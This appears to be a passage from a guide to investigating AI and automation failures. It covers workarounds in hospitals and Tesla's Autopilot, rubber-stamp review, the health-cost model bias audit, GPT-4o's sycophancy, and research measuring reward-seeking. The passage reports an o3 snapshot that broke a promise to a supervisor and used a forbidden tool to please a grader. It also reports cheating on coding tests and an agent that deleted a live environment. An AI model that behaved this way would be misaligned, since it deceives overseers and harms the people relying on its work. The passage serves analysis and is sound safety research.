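Workarounds can last seconds or become permanent. Alter mentions a factory where engineers installed a temporary manual workaround for problems with a new grinding machine. The operators grew so used to it that they stopped the engineers from removing it, and the factory never got the full benefit of the machine.

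The theory works well as a checklist, but it is weakly tested. Alter revised it until it fitted the examples he had collected. He also found no accounts of workarounds that people had considered and then rejected, so an investigator can't use the theory to judge how likely a given obstacle is to produce a workaround. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, add that researchers have used the word "workaround" for different things, which casts doubt on some of their conclusions.

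### Watching, asking and counting

Investigators need to know a procedure in detail to recognise departures from it. Debono and colleagues mapped the prescribed steps at each hospital, using policy documents, training sessions and advice from the people who had installed the system. They then observed all or part of 91 shifts, including nights and weekends. When a nurse departed from the prescribed steps, they asked about it, and they counted the departure as a workaround if it got past some barrier. For example, nurses prepared medicines for several patients at once and told the cups apart by writing bed numbers on alcohol wipes.

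Ordinary shifts matter because they give the investigator something to compare with the bad day. Suppose nurses prepare medicines in batches on 80 percent of the shifts that end in an error, and also on 80 percent of the shifts that don't. Batching then does nothing to explain why the error happened on one shift rather than another. If the figures were 80 percent and 20 percent, the odds ratio would be

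(0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.2 / 0.8) = 16,

and batching would be a strong suspect. An investigator who looked only at the shifts with errors would see the same 80 percent in both cases.

This comparison isn't possible if everyone uses the workaround all the time, because there are no shifts without it. The workaround may still be a necessary condition for the harm. Nurses told Debono and colleagues that certain units didn't tolerate workarounds, so an investigator could compare error rates there with those on other wards, while allowing for other differences between them.

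Interviews can reveal why people adapted as they did, if the questions don't give away the right answer. Asking a nurse "Why didn't you scan the wristband?" implies that she should have. Debono and colleagues asked nurses what they did when something made it difficult to get a medicine to a patient. They also asked when it was acceptable to work around the system. Questions like these let people describe the obstacle before they have to defend themselves.

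Logs are cheaper than observers and can cover everybody. They can show which steps people skipped, did in the wrong order or finished implausibly fast. But staff can also log a check without doing it, so investigators need both logs and observation.

### Barcodes on doorframes

The best model for this kind of inquiry is a study of barcode scanners in hospitals, which involved no AI. Hospitals introduced the scanners to help nurses confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer alerts the nurse if they don't match the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined how this worked in practice at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006.

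They combined five methods. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff and managers, and sat in on meetings about the system. They also drew on an exercise at one hospital in which a team listed all the ways that giving a medicine could go wrong. The team came up with 202, of which 92 involved the scanners. Finally, they went through a month of logs from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses. They found 15 types of workaround:

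| What nurses or doctors did | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a step | 7 | Giving a medicine without scanning the patient; confirming a colleague's high-risk drug without looking at it |
| Did steps in the wrong order | 1 | Recording a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it |
| Did a step in an unauthorised way | 7 | Scanning a copy of the wristband stuck to a doorframe; muting the alarm |

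Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of these workarounds. Twelve were organisational and eleven technological, and the rest had to do with the task, the patient or the building. Some trolleys were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and couldn't see the trolley's warning if they were about to treat the wrong patient. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Few workarounds had a single cause. The researchers linked the failure to scan a medicine to 19 of the 31 causes, so replacing faulty scanners would still have left many medicines unscanned.

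Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of medicines and 4.2 percent of patient identifications. The software prompted them for a reason each time, and their answers suggest where an investigation could start. About 60 percent of the patient overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband, and another 22 percent involved batteries or other equipment. The reasons given for medicine overrides are less helpful, because in 77 percent of cases the nurse reported only that the scan had failed.

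Koppel and colleagues caution against taking 10.3 percent as the rate of workarounds. An override can be proper, for instance if the barcode is torn. And a nurse who scans a copy of a patient's wristband on a doorframe may leave a normal entry in the log, even though she could be about to give the medicine to the wrong person. The logs supplied evidence for only three of the 15 types of workaround.

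The nurses also knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes a later project that used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals, which should reduce this problem. Koppel and colleagues didn't measure harm either, so their study doesn't show which workarounds are the most dangerous. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review from 2025, still lists obstacles they found, including missing barcodes, interruptions and systems that don't fit the way nurses work.

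### Review in name only

The second nurse who confirms a drug without looking is especially relevant to AI, because companies that use software to make important decisions often rely on the same safeguard, a person who approves what the system proposes. Debono and colleagues saw a similar practice, in which the second nurse signed during preparation and never went to the bedside. With either practice, the record shows two checks when only one took place.

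Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on the company's list of acceptable matches, the system flagged the claim, and a company doctor signed off on the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so this average is strong evidence that the doctors weren't judging most of these cases individually.

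Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool that checks the codes on common, relatively cheap procedures, doesn't use AI, and helps doctors get paid faster. It also said that the check happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anybody care. This is a reasonable defence of automatic code-checking, but a weak one of the doctor's signature. The signature adds nothing if the decision needs no medical judgement, and 1.2 seconds isn't enough time if it does. Although the check happens after treatment, a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

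An average can hide a lot, because the doctors approved denials in batches and may have opened a few files. Investigators would do better to look at the whole range of times, and to test the reviewers by mixing in some cases with known errors. What matters is the difference

P(reviewer rejects, given that the system is wrong) − P(reviewer rejects, given that the system is right).

If this is close to zero, the review isn't catching anything, however long it takes.

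The same problem arises with AI agents that ask for permission before they act. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Anthropic worries about "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. But the approval rate doesn't prove that this is happening, because users who read every request would also approve most of them if the requests were mostly sensible.

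Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, so some of them may have replaced a tedious check with a better one, by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. An investigator would need to know whether they interrupt at the right moments, which these percentages don't show. When engineers skip a second person's approval altogether, as employees said happened at Amazon, there should at least be a visible gap in the record, but an approval clicked out of habit looks the same as a considered one.

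### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. The driver has to supervise it constantly. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into crashes between Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It expanded the inquiry in June 2022 under the number EA22-002.

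NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't in use. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain.
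- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how the agency judged the drivers' attention. The agency had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where the agency examined the driver's actions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

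These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for engagement, so the car's monitoring accepted them as engaged, much as a barcode system accepts a copied wristband. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among carmakers because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with one that let them hand over much of the driving. Autosteer resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and switched off if they insisted, whereas the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency thought Autosteer's behaviour could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

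NHTSA called the result "foreseeable misuse". Only some of it was a workaround by Alter's definition. The drivers who cancelled Autosteer by accident had made a mistake, and a clearer display might have helped them. In the frontal crashes, some drivers had probably decided to do something else and others had drifted off, but we can't tell the two groups apart from the braking data. Better monitoring might help both groups, but a warning about the rules would do little for the drivers who drifted off, because they never meant to break them.

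The investigation couldn't establish how common any of this was. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes in which airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police report. Many other carmakers rely on customers to tell them about crashes. NHTSA therefore looked at how avoidable each crash was instead of relying on a simple comparison of crash rates. Drivers who looked away without crashing, or who took over in time, don't appear in the figures. The evidence shows that Autopilot let inattention continue until it was too late to avoid a crash, but not whether people crash more with Autopilot than without it.

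In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, but said it was acting voluntarily and "not concurring with the agency's analysis". The recall was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended Autosteer for people who repeatedly failed those checks.

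NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened another into whether the remedy worked, listing 20 further crashes of the same three kinds. Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional and easy for drivers to reverse. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), nearly 99 percent of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026, but this figure doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

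The agency has since turned to Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA has stepped up an inquiry covering 3.2 million cars, prompted by crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. Condon also describes a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 that killed a woman in her own home. The driver told police that he had self-driving switched on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. An investigator can assume that people's actions made sense to them at the time without believing everything they say afterwards.

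### Violation or repair

One of two common judgements about a workaround is that somebody removed a safeguard and put people at risk, and there is often good evidence for it. At four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, barcode alerts apparently made nurses change what they were doing 23,828 times in one year, for instance by switching to the right patient. A nurse who scans a copied wristband gives up some of that protection. Alter cites a case at an AT&T telephone exchange that served New York's airports. Warnings about battery power had been disabled because of false alarms, and this was one of many reasons why a manageable power cut disrupted the flights of 85,000 passengers.

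The other view is that the workaround kept a poor system running and people would have been worse off without it. Nurses in Australia sometimes had to choose between giving a medicine on an expired prescription and making the patient wait for a doctor to renew it. Following the rules was also hard on staff. Colleagues said that nurses on one ward known for avoiding workarounds often worked through their breaks and went home late.

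A workaround can be both a violation and an adaptation to the system, so it helps to ask whether following the procedure would have prevented the harm, and what would have gone wrong or been left undone if everyone had followed it every day. If the procedure would have prevented the harm without causing much difficulty, there is a good case for enforcing it. If following it would have caused serious problems, the organisation needs to remove the obstacle first. For example, a hospital can't sensibly ban copied wristbands while its trolleys don't fit through the doors. Tesla's drivers are better described as violating the procedure, since watching the road would only have been less convenient, but that doesn't excuse a design that made the violation easy to foresee.

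A successful workaround can also hide the fault that prompted it. At one of the Australian hospitals, an alert for overdue medicines appeared next to the patient's name, where colleagues could see it. Nurses felt it made them look lazy or unable to cope, and some marked late medicines as "delayed" to make it disappear. To anyone checking the screen, the ward would have appeared to be keeping up. Palmer's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* reports Koppel's advice to treat existing workarounds as clues to what needs fixing.

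The same two questions apply when employees use AI tools against their employer's policy. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. Some had put sensitive company information into free public chatbots. That is a risk, and being common doesn't excuse it. But an employer who only blocks the chatbot won't learn what people were using it for, or why the approved tools weren't good enough.

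De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues suggest where approved tools fall short. In the workplace incidents they blamed on a mismatch, workers had mostly wanted systems that were precise, insightful or personal but got ones that were basic, simple or general. Legal work tended to go wrong with AI that was too imaginative, and human resources work with AI that was too fast. Incidents involving overly fast systems have declined, while those involving imaginative ones have increased, probably because of generative AI. The developers in their survey cared more about speed than the workers did, and less about whether a system could explain its output. An investigator can use these findings as a list of obstacles to look for. The findings don't show that workers responded with workarounds, so the investigator would have to observe that directly.

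### Why people hide workarounds

Debono and colleagues found that some nurses denied using workarounds that the researchers had routinely seen. Others lowered their voices, or called what they did "naughty" or "dodgy". They mainly feared being punished if something went wrong. They said managers ignored workarounds as long as the work got done, but would not stand by a nurse who had broken policy when there was an incident. One casual nurse, whom managers had put in charge of a ward's keys against the hospital's rules, expected to be "hung out to dry".

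Nurses in that position have little to gain from telling an investigator the truth. If the inquiry punishes one who does, her colleagues will learn to describe the procedure as written instead of what they do. The investigator then can't find out why nurses use the workaround or how many of them use it, and needs that number to tell whether one nurse was reckless or the ward has a broken scanner.

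Punishment can also make the logs misleading. A nurse who overrides the barcode system leaves a record and a reason. If managers start disciplining people for overrides, it may be safest for her to scan a copied wristband instead. The override rate would fall, and the hospital would appear to be improving while its patients were in more danger. Koppel and colleagues argue for coaching staff rather than punishing them, and for making the policy easier to follow than to work around.

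Some disclosures must still have consequences. Somebody who falsifies records to steal drugs has also found a way around the system, and few people would want an inquiry to protect that. But most of what investigators need to know is far more ordinary, and they can often learn it without asking anyone to confess. Debono and colleagues, for example, asked nurses how they worked around the system themselves, and then how other people did.

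## Finding out what the system was optimising

Investigators can ask a nurse why she left the trolley at the door. With an AI system, they have to work out from documents, data and tests what it was optimising, and the answer may differ from what its makers say it is for. It helps to establish four things separately. For the American health-cost model, which health systems used to pick patients for extra care, they look like this:

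| What to establish | In the health-cost model | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Find patients with complex health needs | Contracts, sales material, design documents, published principles |
| Quantity used in training or tuning | Each patient's medical spending in the following year | The label in the training data, the reward signals and their weights, change logs |
| Threshold, or operating point | Automatic selection for the top 3 percent of scores | Configuration files, the buyer's own policies |
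| What the behaviour shows | High spenders rank above sicker people who cost less | Outputs compared with outcomes that nobody trained the model on; experiments |

The name of a model's output can hide these differences. The health-cost model produced a "risk score", which sounds like a measure of illness, and only the label in the training data shows that it was a forecast of spending. Different people may also choose the label and the threshold. If a vendor trains the model and a hospital sets the threshold, the vendor would need to fix a bad label and the hospital a bad threshold.

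Investigators need to check a system's behaviour separately because it can learn something other than what its developers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which had worked just as well in training. It also mentions a pneumonia model that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. An investigator who read only the training code would have found nothing wrong with either system's training target.

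### How a model inherits the gap in its proxy

Let *N* be what it would cost to give a patient all the care they need, *C* what is actually spent on them, and *R* the model's prediction of *C*. Then

*N* − *R* = (*N* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

More data and better training shrink the second bracket, the model's error in predicting spending, but not the first, the gap between the proxy and the real outcome. That gap matters mainly when it is larger for some patients than for others, because a gap that was the same for everyone would still leave the patients in the right order.

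Suppose a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients who are equally ill. Group A's care costs $2,000 a year for each chronic illness. Group B's care costs $1,800 less per patient, perhaps because its patients find it harder to get appointments. The model predicts everyone's costs perfectly, and the clinic offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

| Chronic illnesses | Patients in each group | Cost in A | Cost in B | Selected from A | Selected from B |
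|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | $6,000 | $4,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | $8,000 | $6,200 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | $10,000 | $8,200 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | $12,000 | $10,200 | 10 | 10 |

Nobody with fewer than three illnesses qualifies, so the clinic selects 80 people from group A and 30 from group B. Group B gets 27 percent of the 110 places, although the groups are equally ill. If the clinic ranked patients by illness and split ties evenly, each group would get 55 places.

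With the same model, the size of the problem depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of $6,000, group B gets 80 of 260 places, or 31 percent, and at $12,000 it gets none.

This kind of gap exists before anybody builds a model. Goodhart's law is about gaps that open up later, because a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Suppose users' approval of a chatbot's answer is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery, which vary independently along bell curves of the same width. If a developer picks the answer with the highest approval out of many, on average half of its lead over a typical answer comes from flattery. Picking from more answers increases both the flattery and the usefulness.

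Investigators have to look for these two kinds of gap in different places. Old records are enough to show that some patients cost less than equally sick ones. But approval may have been quite a good measure of how useful a chatbot's answers were until the developer trained the chatbot on it. In that case, investigators need the answers it gave after that training.

### The audit of the health-cost model

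*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is still the best example of such an inquiry. Outsiders usually have to guess how a commercial model works, but this team had the model's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and data on the patients' later health. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

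The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients above the 55th percentile.

The team first compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The number of recorded illnesses depends partly on who gets diagnosed, but laboratory results also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

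Next they compared spending by Black and White patients with the same score, and found almost no difference. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The model was therefore predicting spending, as its developers had trained it to do. If the problem had been too little data on Black patients, its forecasts of their spending would probably have been poor, and they weren't.

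The remaining step was to compare spending at the same level of illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 less after adjusting for which illnesses they had. The model's inputs excluded race but included the previous year's claims and detailed costs, which already reflected the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including transport, work commitments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Lack of insurance was not a reason, because all the patients were insured.

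The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation, in which correcting the bias raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The team replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No real model could do this, because that would require knowing in advance how ill people were going to be.

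They also trained three new models on different labels, which gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. In each case they looked at the patients above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
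| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label while keeping the same inputs and training method nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which might matter to a hospital trying to save money.

The programme was meant at least partly to reduce costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice. It was also the usual choice. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted costs. But programmes like this one save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. So even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a good reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs.

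Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

After finishing the analysis, the team contacted the model's manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own records of 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The two sides then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. They kept working together on a better version, without pay for the researchers, and hoped to include it in a later release. The 84 percent reduction was calculated from scores on company records,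 so it is good evidence that a new label repairs the ranking, but it doesn't measure how many more sick patients got a nurse.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Developers score a chatbot's answers with several reward signals at once, so there is no single label to look up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The optimisation target is the weighted combination of these signals, and changing one weight can change the effect of the others.

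OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

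OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a single cause without hedging: in this update, "we focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison thought it "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI published a longer account that was more detailed but less certain, which Willison (2025) compared to a good post-mortem of an outage.

In the longer account, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, seemed to make the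 effects worse in some cases.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes could add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.2 points more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 0.3 points more. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favours honesty only when

0.2(1 − *w*) > 0.3*w*, or *w* < 0.4.

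One change raises *w* from 0.2 to 0.35 and passes its tests, and a different change of the same size, tested separately, also passes. Together they raise *w* to 0.5, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI said it often tests adjustments independently before combining them, so it could have missed an effect like this until it tested the combined model.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launching it. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles discourage it and staff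 had discussed the risk for a while. The company gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were unlikely to settle the matter because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that uses them. An investigator should check whether the evidence for launching a system came from the same proxy used to train it.

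OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates. The promise to block launches is the most relevant because, by OpenAI's own account, someone had noticed a problem in time, but its process gave priority to the numbers.

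This explanation is still a hypothesis. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". As Ezell and colleagues point out, the cause wasn't obvious even to the company, which had all the records. OpenAI could have tested the idea by retraining the model without the thumbs signal and measuring sycophancy. Because it suspects that the changes acted in combination, an even better test would be to train a model for every combination of the three changes it named, which would take 2³ = 8 models. Neither account reports such a comparison.

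The accounts also differ on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The earlier one describes it as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, while the later one presents it as an additional signal that came with this update. Both can be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way. Investigators could check this in the change logs. If the signal was largely an old one with a new weight, removing it would be the wrong fix.

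### Testing whether a model seeks reward

In the GPT-4o case, the worry is that training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards and producing it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

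Reward seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026) separates the two with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it can't be seeking reward because it has no concept of a reward. A model is seeking reward without hacking if it could cheat on a programming test but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. So when investigators catch a system cheating, they still don't know whether it learned one trick or a general habit of looking for the scoring rule.

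Ordinary testing can't distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Reading the chain of thought helps only sometimes. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness even though the model never mentioned grading. If researchers state the grader's preference in the prompt, models may recognise the test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

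Their solution is to change what the model has learned about the grader before the test begins:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that describe an imaginary world. In it, the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership (or its users) prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on a matching set with the preferences swapped.
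3. They give both copies the same task, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compare what they do.

The preferences are mostly trivial, such as preferring single or double quotation marks in code, so that neither option is better in itself. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because a model might just copy the description.

The documents need to describe two authorities that conflict. In early trials they described only one, and the models inferred what the others wanted. One version, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a coding style, inferred that the leadership must endorse it too, and adopted it.

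To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version. This is plausible, because the original model already leaned towards the grader, but they proposed it only after seeing the result. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference in one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

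They then applied the method to four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3. The snapshots came from a run without safety training, so they are not the model the public used. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on. The balance between users, leadership and EU law changed much less.

The most striking result is about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. This is how often it broke the promise:

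| Snapshot | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

In one example, which the team says it picked for effect, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and mark an unfinished task as failed. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

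The late snapshot was already breaking its promise about 87 percent of the time before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. The large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This shows that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but not that the documents turned an honest model into a dishonest one.

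The trend is also uncertain because it comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short, simple tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The team had to adjust the recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a null result in a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the recipe needs more work. vigji (2026) got such a result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, after trying to replicate the finding on Olmo 3 during a training course. Olmo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training.

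Knowing why training would produce reward-seeking might help predict where it will appear. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) describes a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can measure these pressures instead of arguing about them.

A textbook case gives the flavour. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers have some trait, such as flattery. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the log-odds of the trait in proportion to

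*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

A rare trait spreads slowly at first, even if it earns a high reward. It can also spread without causing the reward if it tends to appear alongside something else that scores highly. The last bracket is the useful part for an investigator. A developer that kept samples from training could label the flattering answers and check whether they scored higher. For GPT-4o, this would cost far less than training eight new models, but it would be weaker evidence of causation.

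An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards helps a model on almost every task, unlike a trick that only passes one kind of coding test. If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for developers, because adding more varied tasks is a standard way to stop a model from learning the wrong thing.

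### When the target isn't the cause

A sceptic could object that any failure can be redescribed as the pursuit of a wrong target. For example, one could say that Kiro was optimising for deleted environments when it deleted the environment at Amazon. Any behaviour maximises some quantity, so an investigator who picks the quantity after the event can't be wrong and hasn't explained the failure.

The objection is right about a lot of loose talk, but investigators can deal with it by taking the target from records that existed before the incident. Call this target *T*. They can then ask whether the harmful output scored at least as well as the output people wanted:

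*T*(harmful) ≥ *T*(wanted).

The health-cost model's faulty output scored well on its target, because the developers had built it to predict costs and the healthier patient did have bigger bills. GPT-4o's probably did too, although OpenAI hasn't published the scores. In Uber's software, holding back hard braking served the engineers' aim of avoiding false alarms, but discarding Herzberg's earlier positions served no one's aim.

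If the harmful output scored worse on the system's target, the cause is probably not what the system was optimising. The main exception is a system like the coin-collecting agent, which learned to pursue the wrong goal even though its target was sensible. Investigators can check for this by changing the situation so that the target and the learned goal require different behaviour, for example by moving the coin.

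Several ordinary explanations are possible, and each should leave its own evidence. If the cause is a bug or a broken tool, the failures should coincide with error messages and stop after a repair, without retraining. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a caller's past orders. When it makes too many requests, the database rejects them and the agent gives generic advice. The tool's logs would show this cause, but without them an investigator could wrongly conclude that the company had trained the agent to end conversations quickly.

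If missing data caused the problem, the model should predict its proxy poorly, especially for people or situations that were rare in the training data, and adding such cases should help. Obermeyer and colleagues could largely rule out this explanation because the model predicted costs about as accurately for Black patients as for White patients.

If an unclear instruction caused the problem, rewriting it should fix it. For example, a request for a "concise" summary leaves the length open, so an investigator can quickly rerun the system with a request for three sentences and compare the results. A bad instruction can also come from the developer. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator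 could test that explanation by comparing the time of the edit with the time of the first odd replies. If the explanation is right, retraining the model would have been a waste of effort.

Even if these explanations are true, the target may also have been bad. Kiro had an issue to resolve, and deleting and rebuilding the environment may well have counted as resolving it. To say that this was its target, an investigator would need to know how Amazon had trained and instructed the tool, and whether an outage would have lowered its score. If it would have, the investigator would then need to check whether Kiro could access any information showing that the environment was live.

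## Finding out what the organisation rewarded and neglected

Whatever Kiro was optimising when it deleted the environment, people at Amazon had decided what it could access, who had to approve its changes and how often developers should use it. Such decisions are several steps removed from the harm, and the system's logs seldom record them. They are also easy to blame without evidence. Nearly every organisation wants its staff to work quickly and cheaply, so an investigator could truthfully write "commercial pressure" in almost any accident report.

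Two theories from the 1990s make more specific predictions, which an investigator can check against the record.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

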